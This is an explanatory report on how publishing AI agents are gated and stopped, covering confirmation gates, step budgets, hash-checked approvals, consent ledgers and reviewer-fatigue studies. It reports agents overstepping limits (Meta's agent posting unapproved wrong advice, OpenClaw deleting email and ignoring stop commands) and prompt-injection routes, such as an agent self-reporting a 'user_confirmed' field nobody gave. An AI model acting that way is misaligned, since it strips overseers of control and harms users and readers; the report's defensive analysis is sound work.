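# Confirmation gates, step budgets and kill switches for AI agents that publish

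## How a publishing agent works and where it can be stopped

A publishing agent is an AI system that writes content and can publish it or send it to people through its own tool calls. A tool call is a structured request by a language model, such as "create post" or "send email", that ordinary software carries out. Companies can use such agents to run a blog, answer customer emails, post on social media or edit a wiki. A chatbot can write the same texts, but a person has to copy and publish them. A publishing agent can do this itself, so its readers may be the first people to see what it wrote.

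Operators limit these agents with four kinds of control. A confirmation gate holds an action until a person approves, edits or rejects it. A step budget caps the model turns, tool calls, tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), money or time that one run of the agent may use. The closely related rate limit caps how many actions, such as posts, are allowed in a given period. A circuit breaker stops the agent automatically when a measured signal crosses a threshold, and a kill switch lets a person immediately stop one agent or all of them.

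Much of the evidence on these controls comes from coding agents, which write and run software, because programmers adopted agents first. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls by the company's customers and found that nearly half were for software engineering. This evidence applies only partly to publishing, because a coding agent mostly changes files that its user can inspect and restore.

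### The agent loop

A language model produces text and nothing else. The program around it, which engineers call the harness, sends text to the model, reads what comes back and acts on it. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes nearly the same one for Claude. A publishing agent can run on this cycle with different tools:

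1. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the user's request and the record of the session so far.
2. The model reads the prompt and produces a message to the user, a tool call, or both.
3. The harness executes the tool call, if there is one.
4. The harness appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer text back to the model.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model answers without a tool call, or until something stops the run.

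Suppose a railway company's blog agent has to announce a timetable change. In its first round trip, the model requests the page with the new times. In the second it requests "create draft", and in the third "publish post". It then produces a closing message that the announcement is online. The post is already public by the time anyone reads that message.

The agent changes nothing in the world until step 3, so the natural place for a control is between steps 2 and 3. The model chooses which tool to call, but the developer decides whether the call runs. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, a developer can attach a hook, which is code that the harness runs at a fixed point in the loop. A hook that runs before a tool call can inspect, change or block the call. If the harness denies a call, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result. According to Anthropic, the model then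 typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. An agent that cannot call "publish post" but can still send the newsletter may do that instead, so a gate has to cover every tool that reaches readers.

In the same toolkit's default permission mode, a call that no rule allows goes to an approval function that the developer supplies. If there is no such function, the harness denies the call. Engineers call this failing closed, meaning that the software blocks an action when it cannot complete the check. Turns and spending, by contrast, have no limit by default, and an agent without caps on them runs until the model finishes by itself. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers build harnesses, lists the caps that production systems enforce: maximum step counts, cost ceilings, timeouts, and limits on how deeply agents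 may start further agents.

The effect of such a cap depends on what counts as a turn. Anthropic counts each round trip between model and tools as one turn, whereas Bolin uses "turn" for everything between a user's message and the final reply, which may include hundreds of tool calls. Under Anthropic's definition, a cap of two turns would leave the railway blog with an unpublished draft. But the model can request several tool calls in one turn, so a cap of ten turns could still allow more than ten posts.

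There is another gap when the publishing tool comes from outside the agent. Codex confines its own command-line tool to a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. Tools that connect through MCP, a common standard for linking models to other services, fall outside that sandbox and, as Bolin notes, have to enforce their own guardrails. A connection to a blog host or mail service may well use such a tool. If so, the operator has to check the call before it leaves the harness or rely on the receiving platform's limits.

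### The path of a post

Before writing the railway announcement, the agent searches, reads and settles on a topic, and nobody outside sees any of this. Step budgets already apply at this stage, since an agent can use all its steps on research or keep going back and forth between two sources without writing anything.

Then the agent stores a draft in the content management system, the software behind the website. A draft is easy to fix because an editor can rewrite or delete it before readers see it. Automated checks can also run at this point.

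The draft then enters a queue, where an autopublish switch controls whether it goes public automatically or waits at the confirmation gate for a person to approve, edit or reject it. WordPress.com, a blog host, offers such review controls. A rate limit also spaces out the posts leaving the queue, much as Wikipedia's norm for bots spaces out their edits.

When the "publish post" call runs, the page goes live, and many sites automatically email subscribers, update their feed and post a link on social media. A circuit breaker or kill switch can act earlier, while the agent is still researching or drafting. But many of the signals that would trip a breaker, such as complaints or corrections, arrive only after readers have seen something. At that stage, both controls can still stop posts that have not gone out, including those already queued. If twelve approved posts are in a scheduler and the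 switch only ends the agent's loop, the scheduler will still publish all twelve.

After publication, copies of the text exist in subscribers' inboxes, in search engines' stored pages, and in any group chat where someone has pasted a paragraph. None of the four controls acts on these copies.

How useful a review is depends on where the gate sits on this path. Zhou and colleagues distinguish approval before an action, review of its results afterwards, and escalation, in which the agent runs freely until a risk signal brings in a person. For code, review afterwards often works well because the programmer inspects the change before it goes into use. It works equally well for publishing if the action is "create draft", but if the action is "publish post", the public can read the text as soon as the reviewer can.

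### Reversibility and impact

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, sort an agent's actions by whether anyone can undo them (reversibility) and how much damage they do if they are wrong (impact). Their approval gate first blocks any action on a list of forbidden actions, then allows any action on a list of low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. The low-risk list is meant to limit approval fatigue, the decline in attention when a person has to approve many mostly harmless actions. On the railway blog, the gate would allow reading pages and saving drafts, block deleting the site, and send requests to publish to a person.

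In publishing, actions that are equally hard to reverse can differ in impact. A misspelled station name and a wrong departure time for the last train go out through the same tool call and are equally hard to recall, but only the wrong time strands passengers. A rule based on the tool's name can sort actions by reversibility fairly well, but someone or something has to read the text to judge its impact.

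How reversible a post is depends on the definition of reversible, and papers define it differently. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents that have to change course in the middle of a task, calls an action reversible if an inverse action would leave the world exactly as it was. If no exact inverse exists but a follow-up leaves things in an acceptable state, the paper calls the action compensable and gives the example of a sent email followed by a correction. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) instead calls an action reversible if the software running the agent can restore the earlier state alone, from a recent snapshot. This includes a file edit that the software holds in memory until someone confirms it, but not sending an email or posting to a public channel.

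Both answers are useful for a blog post, because unpublishing it restores the website's database exactly but doesn't remove the copies already in people's inboxes. A correction may reach most of the people who read the error. Whether that is acceptable depends on what they did in the meantime, which is again a matter of impact.

Drafting a document can be reversible even when submitting the same document is not. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades twelve classes of agent action. It grades preparing drafts for a person, including draft filings, as fully reversible, and submitting a filing to a regulator as irreversible, with legal effect.

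Operators cannot rely on tools' own annotations for reversibility grades. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 tools into five reversibility classes, using rules that also consider a call's arguments. Arguments matter in publishing because one "create post" call may carry the setting "draft" and the next the setting "public". Of the 481 tools that could be compared, 118 had annotations that pointed to a different class from the one in the paper's registry. The registry is itself a draft, and a lone AI-assisted reviewer agreed with it on only 75 of 148 ratings. In replayed sessions, a guard built on the classes held the relevant action in all 29 runs with an attributable successful attack, compared with 18 for a cruder rule that separates reading from writing. The guard added nine approval points across 1,209 harmless runs. Twenty-nine runs is a small sample, and the abstract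 does not single out publishing.

An incident at Meta in March 2026 shows how a post can cause harm before anyone corrects it. The technology news outlet The Information reported that an engineer had asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question from an internal forum. The agent posted its answer to the forum without the engineer's approval, although only one employee was supposed to see it, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026). A second employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for nearly two hours staff without authorisation could access company and user data, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. Meta confirmed the incident and said that nobody had mishandled user data. This is a mild case of publishing because the audience was internal, but deleting the post would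 not have closed the access once the second employee had acted on the advice.

In Anthropic's sample, only 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. Agents with at least one apparent safeguard made 80% of the calls, and 73% of the calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. All three figures are estimates, because Claude classified the calls and Anthropic could not see its customers' full systems. The 0.8% figure is also a poor guide to publishing agents. An agent that fixes code may make hundreds of harmless calls for every one that sends something outside, but on the railway blog, one call in three did.

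### Software controls and prompt instructions

The easiest confirmation gate to add is a sentence in the prompt, such as "Never publish without asking me first." The model reads it with the rest of its context and will usually comply. But if the model produces a "publish post" call without asking, the sentence doesn't stop the harness from executing it.

Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026), which covers the company's own coding agent, calls an instruction "the wrong tool" for preventing something that must never happen. Claude follows such an instruction most of the time, but may fail to in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or after a prompt injection, which is text planted in material the agent reads so that the model takes it for an instruction. The model also tends to follow instructions less strictly as a developer adds more of them to the system prompt. Anthropic recommends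 hooks and permissions instead, and settings that an administrator deploys and a user cannot override. Anthropic sells the product that contains these hooks, but it is unlikely to have described the model's lapses as a form of advertising.

In February 2026, OpenClaw, an AI agent that takes orders by chat message, deleted email in bulk from Summer Yue's inbox without her approval, according to her account, which Willison (2026) reposted on his blog. She had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness replaces a long conversation with a shorter version that fits into the amount of text the model can take in at once. The shorter version left out her instruction, and the agent began deleting email. She wrote "Do not do that",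 then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW", but the commands kept running until she reached the computer itself.

Her gate and her stop command were both messages to the model. A hook would have kept the rule outside the conversation, where compaction could not remove it, and a kill switch in the harness would have worked whether or not the model complied. This is one user's account of one afternoon, but the mechanism isn't specific to email. A publishing agent that works through a long day of drafts fills its context in the same way.

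Software controls also have weak points. Anthropic also offers hooks that use a model to decide cases that need judgement. The check is certain to run at the set point, but the model's verdict can be wrong. An agent that can run arbitrary commands and has the site's password can also publish without triggering a hook that watches "publish post". Prompt instructions remain useful for tone, sourcing and the choice of topics, where an edit can fix an occasional lapse.

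### An example in numbers

This example uses invented numbers to compare the drawbacks of the controls. An agent drafts 30 posts an hour for eight hours, or 240 posts a day. Of these, 2% contain an error that needs correction. One reviewer can check 40 posts an hour, or one every 90 seconds.

With no controls, the site publishes 240 posts a day and on average 4.8 of them are wrong, about one every 100 minutes. If errors are independent, the probability of a day without any is 0.98²⁴⁰, or roughly 0.8%. A reviewer needs six hours to check every post from that day and could check another ten posts an hour while the agent is running.

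The 2% rate doesn't measure impact, because "an error that needs correction" covers both a misspelled station and a mistake that makes someone miss the last train. In practice, errors also tend to cluster. If the agent misreads one timetable and writes twenty posts from it, all twenty may be wrong, and several error-free days on either side would still bring the average to 2%.

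## Confirmation before publication: what is held and how approval works

A confirmation gate first separates out the calls that don't need a person's approval. On the railway blog, one reviewer already needs six hours a day to read the finished posts. If the agent also asked before every search and saved draft, the reviewer would spend the rest of the day approving those requests.

### Deny, allow, ask

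Huang and Zhou's approval gate works as a short algorithm. When the model requests a tool call, the harness goes through these steps before running it:

1. It compares the call with the deny rules. If one matches, it blocks the call and returns the reason to the model.
2. If no deny rule matches, it compares the call with the allow rules. If one matches, it runs the call.
3. If no rule matches at all, it holds the call and asks a person.

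The order in which the harness applies its rules matters when a call matches two of them. Suppose the railway's agent may edit any page in the travel-tips section but may never change a page about fares. An edit to a travel-tips page about fares matches both rules, and the harness blocks it only if it applies the deny rules first.

Step 3 covers calls that nobody foresaw. For example, if a software update gives the agent a push notification tool that no rule mentions yet, the first notification waits for a person to approve it. If unlisted calls went through, the agent could message every passenger who has the railway's app before anyone had written a rule for the tool.

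A rule can allow a whole tool, such as "create post", or only certain arguments, such as the status "draft". Publishing usually needs rules about arguments, but few products have them. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 widely used agent products for coding, computer use and business as of April 2026. Of the 14 that apply written rules, nine have rules that cover a whole tool or resource, and only three have rules that cover single actions or parameters. Huang and Zhou point out that very fine rules become a burden to maintain, while coarse ones delay safe actions.

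### Which actions wait for a person

The harness can run an allowed call silently, or run it and tell someone. Calls that no deny rule blocks therefore fall into three tiers: proceed, proceed and notify, and hold. Cursor, a coding tool, gives administrators a similar scale of allow, warn, require an extra check, and deny, according to Wang and colleagues. The railway might sort its agent's actions like this:

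| Action | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read pages, search, save a draft | Proceed | Readers see nothing, and an editor can discard the draft |
| Take down a post | Proceed and notify | Speed helps if the post is wrong, and an editor can restore it |
| Postpone a scheduled post | Proceed and notify | Nothing new becomes public, but the news may go stale |
| Schedule a new post | Hold | The post goes public later without another tool call |
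| Publish a post or send a newsletter | Hold | Copies leave the site at once |
| Edit a live page | Hold | Visitors see the new text as soon as the call runs |

A gate on "publish post" alone won't stop a scheduled post, which nobody outside can read yet but which the scheduler will release on its own. The railway can put the gate at the scheduling call or at the moment of release. A reviewer at the moment of release can compare the text with that day's facts, but has to be at work when the post is due. If the railway lets the agent schedule posts and only notifies an editor, it is using a hold window, in which a post goes out unless someone objects.

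Edits to live pages are easy to overlook because they create nothing new. However, a changed departure time on an existing page reaches passengers faster than a new post does, since they already have the page bookmarked. A small edit can also change several pages. On WordPress.com, a new image caption appears immediately wherever the site uses that image. WordPress VIP's *WordPress MCP tools*, the tool list of a separate WordPress hosting product, similarly warns that all visitors see changes to menu items at once. It is safest for the agent to edit a copy of the page and for the gate to hold the step that replaces the live version.

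The middle tier only works if someone reads the notification while a reversal still helps. It works for postponing a post, but much less well for sending an email to 10,000 subscribers.

### Pausing and resuming the agent

When the harness holds a call, it has to pause the loop, perhaps for a whole weekend, and later resume from the same point. Because the model works from the session record that the harness sends it, the harness can save that record and the pending call to a database, shut down, and resume on Monday on a different machine.

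When the model requests several calls in one turn and only one needs approval, the harness needs a rule for handling the others. Running them immediately is usually fine for searches, but if one posts a link to the article still awaiting approval, readers who follow it will reach an error page.

The reviewer needs to see the full text as readers will see it, including the title, pictures and links, as well as the site, account, mailing list and time of publication. Many products show much less. According to Wang and colleagues, the default prompts of ChatGPT Actions and of Manus, a general-purpose agent, amount to "Allow this action?" without context, so the user has to guess. For an edit to a live page, the most useful display is a comparison of the old and new text, which Claude Code already offers for changes to files.

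Approving a post also approves its settings. On WordPress.com, the call that creates a post can include newsletter and social media sharing options, so a reviewer who sees only the article may approve an email to every subscriber without realising it.

Most often, the products in the survey let the user answer yes or no, with an option to remember the answer. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also lets the reviewer edit the call, and this third option suits publishing well because most drafts need a small repair. The harness has to do something different after each answer:

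- If the reviewer approves, the harness runs the stored call. It doesn't ask the model to produce the call again, because the second version might differ.
- If the reviewer edits, the harness applies the deny rules to the new version, runs it, and adds the change to the session record. Without that last step, the model continues from its own draft and may repeat the old departure time in the newsletter.
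- If the reviewer rejects, the harness returns the rejection, preferably with a reason, and the model can revise the draft. A revised draft is a new request and needs a new answer.

If the harness crashes just after publishing a post, it may restart with an approved call in its database but no recorded result, and publish the post again. Developers can prevent this by giving each approval an identifier that the publishing service accepts only once.

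### Approving one exact version

Before an approved call runs, the agent may revise the draft, a colleague may correct it, or someone may change the mailing list. If the approval applies to "the timetable post" in general, whatever text is under that name when the call runs goes out.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on coding agents in which the action that ran could differ from the one the user had approved. One of the paper's design principles is to show the reviewer the actual tool, file and recipient as recorded by trusted software, not the agent's paraphrase, and to check again if any of the three changes after the review.

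The usual way to detect a change is to compare hashes. A hash is a short string that software computes from data. SHA-256, a common method, turns a text of any length into 64 characters. The same text always produces the same hash, and even changing "23:40" to "23:10" produces a very different one. The gate computes the hash when it shows the post to the reviewer and stores it with the approval. Just before publication, it computes the hash again. If the two differ, the gate blocks the call and sends the post back to the reviewer.

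The hash protects only the data it covers, so it has to include the destination, the time and the settings as well as the text. Pictures are often left unprotected. If the post contains only a picture's address, someone can replace the picture without changing the text or its hash. For an edit to a live page, the gate should also store a hash of the old version, because the reviewer approved a change to that version and a colleague may correct the page before the edit is published.

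It is better to save the draft before the gate computes the hash, and to have the reviewer approve the saved version. WordPress.com may strip some formatting when it saves a post, and it returns a warning that lists what it removed. If the reviewer had approved the model's original text, its hash would not match the saved post, and the approved version would differ from the one readers see.

Reviewers sometimes don't answer. They may have read the post and found it fine, or they may be on a train without reception. The software can't distinguish these cases, so it should fail closed and leave the post as a draft. On the railway blog, 60 posts pile up while the reviewer is away for two hours. If silence counted as approval, all 60 would go out unread, and on average 1.2 of them would be wrong.

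Approvals should expire too. An announcement that was correct on Friday may be wrong by Wednesday, even though its hash hasn't changed. But when the waiting item is a correction, failing closed leaves the error online until somebody answers. A site can shorten this delay by putting corrections at the front of the queue and naming a second person who may approve them.

### WordPress.com's write tools

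WordPress.com, a large blog host, combined these controls. From October 2025, outside agents such as Claude and ChatGPT could read a customer's site through MCP. On 20 March 2026, the company added 19 write operations for posts, pages, comments, categories, tags and media, according to The Next Web's *WordPress.com lets AI agents write, publish, and manage your site* (2026).

The site's owner can switch each operation on or off separately. New posts and pages start as drafts. Before each change, the agent describes the change and asks for confirmation. If the page is live, it also warns that visitors will see the change immediately. Deleted posts, pages and comments stay in the trash for 30 days. Categories and tags have no trash, so the agent has to warn the user that deletion is permanent and get an additional confirmation. The Next Web lists media as recoverable too, but a later version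 of the company's support page, *Enable MCP tool access for AI agents*, lists media deletion as permanent.

WordPress's ordinary user roles also apply. An agent using an Editor's account can create and edit posts but can't change the site's settings, and one using a Contributor's account can write drafts but can't publish them. An activity log records every change.

According to the company's announcement, quoted in webhosting.today's *WordPress.com gives AI agents write access to your site* (2026), the agent "describes exactly what it plans to do and asks for your explicit confirmation". The agent then has to include a "user_confirmed" field, which it fills in itself, in its call to the server, according to a mirrored copy of the *WordPress.com MCP tools reference*. The reference mentions no way for the server to get the answer directly from the user, such as through a button in the WordPress.com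 dashboard.

The server can refuse a call that lacks the field, but it apparently can't verify that the user actually gave approval. PPC Land (2026) reported that the approval requirement exists "at the protocol level" and that the agent therefore cannot act autonomously. The documented mechanism doesn't support such a strong claim. It is closer to Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw not to act without her, which the model followed until the instruction dropped out of its context. A prompt injection could exploit the same weakness. If an agent answers readers' comments, an instruction planted in one might cause it to publish something and report a confirmation that nobody gave. A program that runs the agent can still add its own gate by asking the user before it sends any call to WordPress.com, but that protection depends on the program and its settings.

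The toggles don't solve this problem, because one operation covers both drafting and publishing. The default status for a new post in the reference is "draft", but the agent can set it to "publish", or to "future" to schedule the post. An owner who switches on "create post" to get drafts therefore also allows publishing. A user role works better, because WordPress applies it to everything the account does, whatever the agent reports. A cautious owner can connect the agent through a Contributor's account and have an Editor publish the drafts. This is a real confirmation gate, although the Editor has to log in to publish each draft.

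Confirmation of each change now seems to be optional. Anthropic's *WordPress.com*, a later entry in its directory of connectors for Claude, says users can choose whether the agent asks before every change "or goes ahead on its own". The entry also lists tools for attaching domains and changing the account's currency, which go well beyond the six types of content in the March release. If an owner's rules covered only those six types, step 3 of the gate would need to catch the new tools.

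### How other products ask for approval

Wang and colleagues found confirmation gates, which they call runtime approval, in 15 of the 21 products. Only five of the 59 research papers in their sample proposed one. They compare the designs along six dimensions: what the person approves, how finely the product divides the approvals, what triggers a request, which answers the person can give, how the product reduces the number of requests, and how much the product shows.

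The person may approve a single command, a batch of related operations, a whole plan, a change to a file, or wider permissions for the agent. An editor can approve a plan listing twenty topics in a minute, and that approval can replace the discussion of what to write. The finished posts still need their own check, because the plan doesn't contain the departure times, and a wrong departure time is the kind of error the railway worries about.

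An approval can cover one command, one tool, one plan or an entire session. Broader approvals mean fewer interruptions. Some products require approval before every action. Others require it when a call matches a dangerous pattern, when the estimated risk is high, or when the agent reports low confidence. The confidence trigger is weak for publishing, because an agent that has misread a timetable may still report high confidence.

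Products try to limit approval fatigue mainly by asking less often. The most common method is an "always allow" button, and each click permanently widens what the agent may do. In a coding tool, a click might cover one kind of test, but on the railway blog, clicking it once for "publish post" would let the agent publish every later post without approval.

Coding agents can also work freely inside a sandbox and ask for approval only when an action would reach outside it. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that this reduced approval prompts in Claude Code by 84%. A publisher can treat the draft folder as a sandbox. The agent may edit drafts there without asking, and the gate holds anything that would leave the folder. The reduction would probably be smaller for an agent that publishes often, because a larger share of its calls would need approval.

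The amount of detail in an approval request is badly matched to how often users see that kind of request. The most common request shows one command on one line, while the most detailed displays, such as comparisons of old and new text, accompany less common requests.

The survey relies on products' public documentation, so it may miss internal safeguards. Two researchers independently coded a fifth of the material, and one of them coded the rest with spot checks by the other. The survey also uses its counts to argue that agents need human approval, but the popularity of approval prompts is weak evidence that they work. Companies may install them because they are easy to build.

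### Harmless steps that add up

Even an accurately displayed request can mislead a reviewer if it covers only the next step. Suppose the railway asks its agent for a post about punctuality and allows it to use only monthly totals from an internal incident log. An instruction planted in a supplier's document leads the agent to copy whole rows, including passengers' names, into a file called punctuality.csv. The agent then asks to publish the post with the file attached. The site is correct, the tool is permitted and the article reads well, so a reviewer who sees only this step could approve it and publish the names.

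Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, because someone can recognise it only by connecting the pending action with earlier ones. Their own example involves supplier invoices and an auditor who should receive only the totals. They contrast it with a local violation, such as sending a file to a forbidden address, which is visible in the call itself. A gate that examines each call separately can catch local violations but not cumulative ones.

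Their remedy, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, begins with a recorder that logs the agent's actual calls and their effects and ignores the agent's own account of them. From this log, a monitor tracks where each file came from. If the agent writes a new file z′ after reading files z₁ to zₖ, the new file inherits all their origins:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

Here L(z) is the set of sources that z may derive from. The rule is deliberately cautious. The monitor doesn't detect whether the agent copied names from the log, so it treats the new file as if it might contain them.

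Before an important action, the monitor compares the likely effect with the user's original instruction. It returns "unknown" if its record is incomplete, "violation" if the effect conflicts with the instruction, and "allowed" otherwise. The reviewer doesn't see this verdict. The screen shows the original instruction word for word, the exact pending action, and one sentence that connects them, with links to the logged events behind it. For the railway, that sentence might read: "The attachment was built from rows of the incident log, and publishing would make it available to all visitors."

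To test the display, the researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned each to one of four interfaces. Each volunteer decided whether to approve 12 requests, half of them harmful, in tasks such as email, cloud documents and purchasing. The full log and the ledger contained identical facts, so any difference in results between them would come from how those facts were arranged.

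| Interface | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Full log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Consent ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing users the facts. Harmful approvals fell by 37 between the first row and the last, and 27 of that drop had already occurred with the full log. The ledger's contribution is uncertain. After adjustment, it reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% credible interval, the range that probably contains the true effect, runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Each interface had only 20 users, and the researchers did not register their analysis in advance. A publisher with little time to build an interface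 would do well to show the exact arguments, the original instruction and the history first, and add the summary sentence later.

In the table, people who saw more information also rejected more harmless requests. If the rates carried over to the railway's 240 posts a day, of which 4.8 are wrong, reviewers who saw the short description would let through 2.6 wrong posts and block about 20 good ones. Reviewers who saw the ledger would let through 1.2 and block about 33. The ledger would therefore stop one or two more errors a day but block about 14 more good posts. The rates probably wouldn't carry over, because half of the requests in the study were harmful, and reviewers who rarely see a bad post tend to approve more of everything. Even so, a site will overrate its gate if it counts the errors stopped but not the good posts blocked.

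The ledger didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of steps. Seven of 30 such requests got through with the ledger, the same number as with the log. One sentence may be too short to explain how names travelled through three files.

The researchers also tested the monitor on scripted cases, without people. Of 120 violations, it flagged 107, missed seven, and returned "unknown" for six. It raised false alarms on five of 120 harmless cases. When the monitor automatically blocked both violations and unknowns, one agent did something unauthorised in 6 of 120 attacked runs, down from 52, and another did so in 7, down from 58. Each agent completed four fewer harmless tasks out of 120. Both agents used small language models with about eight billion parameters, so the test is weak evidence of how a much more capable agent would behave under attack.

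The monitor found 69 of 80 cumulative violations when it had the links between files that show their origins, 48 without those links, and 16 without any memory of earlier steps. It also missed more violations when the log was incomplete, finding 51 after the researchers removed part of it. Blocking every unknown case reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 76.7%. The researchers suggest sending unknown cases to a person, with a note on what is missing.

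Two difficulties would be worse in publishing. An agent that works all day in one session reads hundreds of pages, and the cautious rule could treat its evening posts as based on everything it read that morning. If one of those pages was confidential, the monitor might flag every later post, and the railway would have to start a fresh session for each article. The monitor also checks only whether the agent was allowed to use a source, so a wrong departure time copied from an outdated but permitted timetable would pass, and the reviewer would still have to notice it.

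## What human reviewers catch

In the consent ledger experiment, half of the requests were harmful. A reviewer on a working site may approve hundreds of harmless requests before a bad one arrives, and approval fatigue builds up along the way. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, can affect even the first request. *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, a 2025 study of AI-assisted scientific writing, distinguishes two errors that result from this bias. A person makes an error of commission by accepting an AI's mistake, and an error of omission by failing to notice a problem that the AI missed. A railway editor would make the first error by approving a wrong departure time, and the second by not noticing that a post leaves out a cancelled train.

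### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 professional testers the company hired through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

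Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a model checks tool calls in place of a person. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and its rate stayed flat regardless of session length.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. The remaining cells of this table follow by subtraction:

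| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught about 5% of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so a person answering prompts this way would have added little as a second check behind the classifier. Someone who saw only a few selected requests might do better, but the experiment didn't test that.

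With so many testers, chance could move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points in either direction. The decline over a session is less certain, because Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in each group or how it chose when to make the swap. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through quickly from the start, which would explain part of the decline. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a later study of developers who use coding agents, still lists as a hypothesis that people review less closely as they receive more requests in a session.

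### What approval rates can show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the same post. An earlier Anthropic report, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many people click without reading. That may be true, but the rate alone can't prove it, because most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too.

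Let p be the share of requests that are harmful, c the share of harmful requests that the reviewer catches, and f the reviewer's false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the reviewer blocks. Then:

rejection rate = p × c + (1 − p) × f

Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful. A reviewer who catches every harmful request and also rejects 2.9% of the harmless ones approves 97% of all requests. A reviewer who rejects 3% at random without reading them also approves 97%, but catches only 3% of the harmful requests. On the railway blog, where 2% of posts are wrong, a perfect editor would approve 98%.

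*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which includes an experiment with 36 people supervising a coding agent, describes a lapse in oversight as accepting output without evaluating it sufficiently. An approval log can't reveal such a lapse because it records careful and careless approvals the same way. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users became less attentive or that the agent made fewer questionable requests.

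The same company's users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents to them. This suggests that they read some requests, but a user may reject a plan because another approach seems better, and rejecting it before work begins wastes little effort. The two rejection rates therefore measure attention to different kinds of problems.

Rates vary even more between settings. In a New York health system, 75 health professionals used 19.4% of AI-drafted replies to patients, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). The AI drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so the unused drafts were often unneeded.

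Users' settings are better evidence that people are tired of the prompts, because stopping the prompts takes a deliberate choice. As of June 2026, 62% of Claude Code's users had either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

### Objections to the experiment

Anthropic published the experiment while defending its decision to start new sessions on several of its plans in auto mode from 14 August 2026. A comparison with inattentive humans makes that decision look good. The vendor recorded the answers, which offers some protection against bias. But the post gives no false positive rates, so it doesn't show how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode would have blocked.

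The testers also had little to lose. On their own projects, a bad command might have deleted a month's work, but here they may have assumed that the vendor's environment was safe. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and the command was meant to be obviously dangerous. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

Anthropic has some evidence from real projects. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Severe harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have differed in other ways, and flagged sessions are unusual by definition. The comparison makes it less likely that human review performed poorly only because of the test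 environment, but it can't confirm the 13.6% figure.

The experiment compares auto mode with how people typically click through prompts, which is a low standard. In the earlier report, Anthropic conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. The August post still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In a blog post on the announcement, Willison (2026) agreed that constant confirmation doesn't produce safe behaviour, but noted that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

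For a publisher, the main difficulty is that reviewing commands differs from reviewing articles. Posts should be easier to review, because any editor can read a post about train times, while many people can't tell what a long command will do. But a command that deletes a database looks different from one that lists files, whereas 23:10 looks as plausible as 23:40, and an editor can find that error only by checking the timetable. The catch rate for posts could therefore be well above 13.6% or below it, depending on the kind of error.

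### Reviewers of posts and messages

One experiment did include a request to publish. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the user's task, including a public post announcing that the user was travelling.

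Of the 34 participants who had to approve every action, 27 refused the post. This group blocked 59.6% of all unrequested actions, far more than Anthropic's testers caught. Their job was easier because the sessions were short, the descriptions were in plain language and more than a third of the requests were bad. They were also less strict about actions that seemed helpful, and 30 of the 34 let the agent make an unrequested call to the airport. Most importantly for publishing, they only had to judge whether the user wanted a post, not whether its text was true.

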